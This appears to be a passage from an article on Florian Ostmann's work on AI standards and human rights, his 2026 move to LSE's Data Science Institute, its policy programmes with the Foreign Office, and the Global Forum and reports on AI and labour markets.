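Ostmann also argues that standards should cover the use of AI systems as well as their properties. Traditionally, standards have mostly specified the properties of a product, such as its accuracy or strength. He told the forum that this is not enough for AI, because some of the worst effects on human rights come from how people use a system, whether or not it meets its specifications. For example, police could use a facial recognition system to track peaceful protesters even if it identifies people accurately and treats every group alike.

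This makes it more important who writes the standards. Engineers can settle how to test a camera's accuracy, but deciding when the police may point it at a crowd means weighing people's rights against one another. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. The Institute called its research inconclusive because it relied on limited public information and a few experts. But its doubts about legitimacy apply more strongly to the wider standards Ostmann wants than to narrow technical ones, and better training for committee members would not fully address them. Legislators could partly address them by deciding which uses are acceptable and leaving standards bodies to work out how to follow those decisions.

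### Who should write them

Industry has the strongest position on most standards committees, and critics think this affects the standards they produce. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, objects in *Bias baked in* (2025) that European standards are meant to serve industry as well as public policy. Those two aims can conflict when a policy protects citizens' rights. In *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)*, Bryson (2023) worried that standards too often serve regulatory capture, in which businesses gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. Her view carries some weight because she had co-written a much-cited 2017 article on standards for ethical design.

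Ostmann accepts that participation is unequal. He discussed the problem in July 2025 at a UN forum on digital policy, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* (2025). He said that civil society organisations have much of the expertise on human rights but little presence on the committees, and that poorer countries have too few representatives. He added that a company might send an engineer when its human rights staff know more about the question, and that it should probably sometimes send both.

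He gave two main reasons for the imbalance. The first is money, since an AI company has a commercial reason to pay someone to sit on a committee, while a charity has to take the time from its other work. The second is skills, including confidence. Ostmann and his colleagues often avoid the phrase "technical standards" because it puts people off. He said that some of the most important AI standards are about management, and that "you don't need to be a computer scientist" to write a good one.

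The Hub's training deals with the second problem better than the first. At the 2024 forum, an audience member who had worked on an Indian-Australian project on blockchain standards said that most people stayed away because taking part was impractical, not because they thought standards were unimportant. The work takes a lot of time and is usually unpaid. Gbenga Sesan, who runs the African digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative, said that he and his colleagues had debated for years whether taking part was worth the expense. Ostmann agreed at the same session that awareness was improving but the shortage of money remained.

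Greater participation could also make standards slower to write, because more people have to agree. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes the same trade-off and suggests that smaller groups of like-minded countries could move faster on some subjects, but with less legitimacy. Ostmann's remedy for industry's dominance could therefore add to the delays that companies complain about.

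Even a charity that can afford to take part has to choose which standards to work on. Ostmann said in 2025 that the Hub's database held more than 250. Civil society groups had told him they would ideally like a single general standard on AI and human rights, because they could focus on one project and, in theory, cover the whole field. But he warned that companies often prefer narrower standards for their own industry or a particular application, and may make little use of a general one. In his view, human rights have to be part of the standards that companies will actually adopt.

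He is probably right about where the influence lies, but his advice is expensive to follow. A charity concerned about discrimination might have to join separate committees on recruitment, lending and healthcare, each with its own meetings and drafts, while a company could send staff only to the committee that matters to its business. The Hub can help the charity choose between committees, but the charity would need outside funding to attend them all.

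## The move to the London School of Economics in 2026

On 25 March 2026, LSE announced that Ostmann and Chris Thomas had joined its Data Science Institute (DSI), Ostmann as Distinguished Policy Fellow and Thomas as Policy Fellow. Both had started some weeks earlier, and in February they were leading an LSE programme on AI governance in Manila. Ostmann also spoke at the AI Standards Hub's Glasgow summit the week before the announcement.

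LSE gave them a central role in running the Global Forum on AI and the Social Sciences, a new annual conference, and producing the accompanying *State of AI and Society* report. They would also lead an expansion of the DSI's work on AI governance and regulatory innovation, with an emphasis on helping policymakers gain the knowledge and skills to deal with AI themselves. As members of the DSI's academic team, they would help set its research priorities and look for partners and funding.

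The governance work closely resembles Ostmann's old job, down to the phrase "regulatory innovation", which was in his title at the Turing. The Forum is a bigger change, because its first subject was AI's effect on jobs, which also involves tax, welfare and employment policy. At the Turing he mostly studied how regulators and standards bodies could govern AI systems. On paper, standards are a smaller part of the new post. The announcement mentions the Hub only as part of his former job, but according to his LSE profile, he is responsible for projects on both regulatory and non-regulatory governance, and the latter would include standards.

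### Colleagues from the Turing

Cosmina Dorobantu had moved to LSE before Ostmann; LSE (2025) announced her appointment as Professor in Practice at the DSI on 16 September 2025. Helen Margetts was by then a senior adviser and visiting professor there, while keeping her chair at the Oxford Internet Institute. On 22 June 2026, LSE (2026) named Margetts as the DSI's director and Dorobantu as co-director. Ostmann therefore works again in an organisation run by Margetts and Dorobantu, the two founders of the Turing's Public Policy Programme.

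LSE wants Margetts to turn the DSI into a Global Institute for Technology and Society, where social scientists would study AI's effects and help shape how companies and governments develop it. The plan predates Ostmann's appointment, as LSE gave Dorobantu a leading part in it in September 2025. In August 2026 the DSI announced that its undergraduate modules would move to LSE's Department of Methodology, according to LSE's *Latest news from the Data Science Institute*.

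Margetts directed the Public Policy Programme from 2018 to 2025. According to LSE, the programme had over 55 full-time researchers and more than 100 public-sector partners, including government departments, regulators, local authorities and the United Nations. With the four moves LSE announced, the programme therefore lost its founders and two of its specialists in regulation, but only a small part of its staff.

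LSE also credits the programme with informing the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on harmful online content, and with shaping policy across the global south. It makes these claims in announcements praising new appointees, without evidence of what the programme changed.

None of the announcements gives a reason for Ostmann's departure from the Turing. Dorobantu said she chose LSE because she wanted to build an institute that "champions the social sciences" and thought LSE was the best place to do it. LSE quotes no similar statement from Ostmann, and the fact that he followed former colleagues does not show why he left.

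### Programmes with the Foreign Office

Ostmann and Thomas's first known project at LSE was a series of programmes for policymakers abroad, which they designed and led with the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). FCDO officials based in the host countries helped them adapt the sessions to local concerns. Dorobantu joined them for the Latin American part.

The Manila programme in February dealt with bills on AI then before the Philippine Senate and House of Representatives. LSE (2026) reported on 30 April that participants discussed whether the country's institutions were ready and how the proposals would fit with existing law. If legislators wanted to create a new body to check AI systems that select job applicants, for example, they would have to decide how its powers relate to those of the authorities that already enforce labour and privacy law, and whether it could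 hire people able to examine the systems. Otherwise an employer might face conflicting instructions, or a rule that nobody had the skill to enforce. Ostmann and Thomas had studied the same problem among UK regulators.

In March they ran workshops for Latin American policymakers with the broader aim of letting countries compare problems with one another and with the UK. The first set, in the Mexican Senate in Mexico City, included members of Mexico's legislative and executive branches and Colombian experts who had advised their government on AI. The second set, at the British Embassy in Brasília, included officials and other specialists from Brazil, Argentina and Chile. Participants attended lectures, then identified shared problems in group discussions and looked for ways to work on them together.

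The participants in Brasília included representatives of Brazil's data protection authority, which LSE expects to become the main authority for AI under the country's proposed regulation. The UK has no main authority for AI. Using an existing regulator would save Brazil from setting up a new one, but the data protection authority would have to learn about dangers that have little to do with privacy, such as a faulty AI system in a factory, and work with the regulators that already know the industries involved. The UK regulators whom Ostmann and his colleagues interviewed in 2022 had opposed a single AI regulator, so he could describe both the case against concentrating powers and the difficulty of coordinating many separate bodies.

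Ostmann said the programmes were "built around meaningful knowledge exchange" and that working with the FCDO had let the team respond to national and regional priorities. He also thanked participants for insights that were helping to shape the Forum. Each Latin American programme had included a session on AI and the future of work, where participants described how their countries might manage workers' moves out of jobs that AI changes or replaces.

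LSE organised the programmes it describes in its report. It gives no attendance figures and names no bill or policy that changed as a result. An amendment would in any case be hard to trace to a few days of workshops, and the report appeared only weeks after the last one.

The FCDO's role also matters for interpreting the programmes because one of their stated purposes was "international regulatory alignment", or making different countries' rules more compatible. A company that sells the same software in Manila and London benefits if it can meet both countries' requirements with one set of tests and documents, and so does a government that wants to promote its exports. Compatible rules may also suit the Philippines or Brazil, but legislators there could have good reasons to choose stricter or different ones. Ostmann described the programmes as an exchange shaped by what the host countries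 wanted, which suggests that he did not see his task as promoting a British model. The participants' views would be better evidence of how the exchange worked in practice.

### The Global Forum

LSE had announced the Forum on 12 February 2026, when the American John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation gave the school $2 million to set it up. According to LSE (2026), Dorobantu and Margetts lead the Forum, which will take up a different question about AI's social and economic effects each year. Dorobantu said it would put social science research at the centre of the discussion and lead to "concrete commitments and action".

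The first Forum, on AI and labour markets, took place at LSE on 16 and 17 September 2026. LSE organised it in partnership with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for employment, and the OECD took part. Attendance was by invitation only, but LSE livestreamed key sessions and later published recordings. Ostmann and Thomas's job was to help deliver the event. When they were appointed, Margetts said they would help to make it "intellectually rigorous, globally relevant, and grounded in real policy challenges".

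The first day was about evidence. According to the event programme, LSE's *Global Forum 2026*, speakers asked whether AI differs from earlier technological revolutions in its effect on employment, and what kinds of work it cannot reach. Separate sessions covered the number of jobs and their quality. Others compared South Africa, China, India and South Korea, and then whole regions, since a finding from one country may not hold in another. For instance, an AI system that answers customers' calls could threaten jobs in a country that runs call centres for foreign companies while lowering costs in those companies' home countries.

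The second day turned to what governments and trade unions could do. The union session had speakers from the UK, South Korea and Latin America, and later talks covered human rights and workers' power.

Unions had a much stronger presence at LSE's Global Forum 2026 than civil society groups usually have on standards committees. The list of speakers includes at least six people from trade unions or their federations and five from technology companies, among them Google's chief economist. Conference organisers can correct an imbalance by choosing whom to invite, while the make-up of a standards committee depends largely on who has the resources to keep attending. However, a conference speaker has less influence than a committee member, who helps decide the wording of a document that companies may follow for years.

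LSE tried to give the discussion some practical effect through a Commitment Charter, which was to invite policymakers, funders, companies and researchers to pledge to work together. It also encouraged organisations to use the Forum to release data, publish research or promise money, and 15 of them made announcements. These are voluntary commitments, a form of the non-regulatory governance that Ostmann has long studied. Their value depends on how specific they are, since a promise to release a dataset by a certain date is much easier to check than a promise to collaborate.

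On the Forum's opening day, LSE also announced $1.5 million from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for research on AI and the economy that is meant to fill gaps in the evidence and inform economic policy. Google has a commercial interest in what governments conclude about AI and jobs, so readers will want to know whether LSE's researchers chose their own questions and were free to publish findings Google might not like. The grant does not by itself cast doubt on the work presented at the Forum, whose main supporter was the MacArthur Foundation.

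### The reports on AI and work

LSE planned to produce three assessments for the event, one on AI's quantitative effects on labour markets, one on job quality and one on policy options, according to its *About the Global Forum 2026*. It has published the first two, according to its *Global Forum for AI and the Social Sciences*. Ostmann co-wrote the second, *AI's Impacts on the Quality of Work*, with Thomas, Dorobantu, Margetts, Rebecca Clark, Georgia Meyer and Akash Uppal. He did not co-write the first, *AI's Quantitative Impacts on Labour Markets*, whose first author is Dorobantu.

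Both are part of the *State of AI and Society* series, which brings together existing research on a subject and identifies what remains unknown. The Forum's session on job quality presented LSE's research and a panel's views. It covered which aspects of a job matter, what evidence there is that AI affects them, and which questions researchers should study next.

An example from a single workplace illustrates the division between the two reports. Suppose an insurer employs 100 people to handle claims and buys an AI system that drafts their decisions. If it dismisses 20 of them, the change appears in employment figures. If it keeps all 100 but expects each to handle twice as many claims, while software records how long they take, the job gets worse but the employment figures stay the same. The insurer could also use the system for routine letters and give staff more time for difficult cases,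 which many of them might prefer. The effect on staff depends on how the employer uses the system as well as on its capabilities. Ostmann had similarly argued that standards should cover how people use AI and not only its technical properties.

Job quality is also harder to measure than employment. A researcher can count the insurer's staff before and after it buys the system, but has to decide what would make their work better or worse. Staff may be glad to lose the routine letters but resent the timing of their work, and an average satisfaction score could hide both reactions. If the unhappiest staff have already resigned, a survey of those who remain will make the change look better than it was. If the insurer also raised pay that year, the effects of the raise and the software will be hard to separate.

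A review of existing research can compare studies that handle these problems differently, but it cannot answer questions that researchers have not studied. The studies it relies on also take time to carry out and publish, and employers keep changing the AI systems they use in the meantime. A study of staff who use AI to draft letters may be a poor guide to what happens when AI handles whole claims and staff only check the results.

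LSE has not published the third assessment in the series, which covers policy options, so Ostmann has not argued there for particular policies. The Forum discussed policy options in a session on skills, welfare, regulation, taxation and monetary policy, including the reasons for using each and the evidence for specific proposals. Ostmann had worked on taxation at Harvard, in his paper on taxing robots.

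The choice among these policies depends partly on which of the two effects is larger. Retraining and unemployment benefits could help the 20 claims handlers who lost their jobs, but would do little for the 100 who kept theirs and are now constantly timed. Limits on monitoring, or a right to be consulted before the insurer installs the system, would help those 100 more. A robot tax might slow the dismissals or raise money for those dismissed, but an insurer that kept all its staff might not have to pay it.

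The next session examined the institutions, procedures and expertise that governments need to tell which of these things is happening, with speakers on the approaches of Spain, South Korea and Chile. Its subject was close to the question that Ostmann and his colleagues had put to UK regulators in 2022, but it now also concerned labour ministries and economic policymakers. A labour ministry may know a lot about employment law and very little about the software that allocates shifts, while a technology ministry may have the opposite problem.
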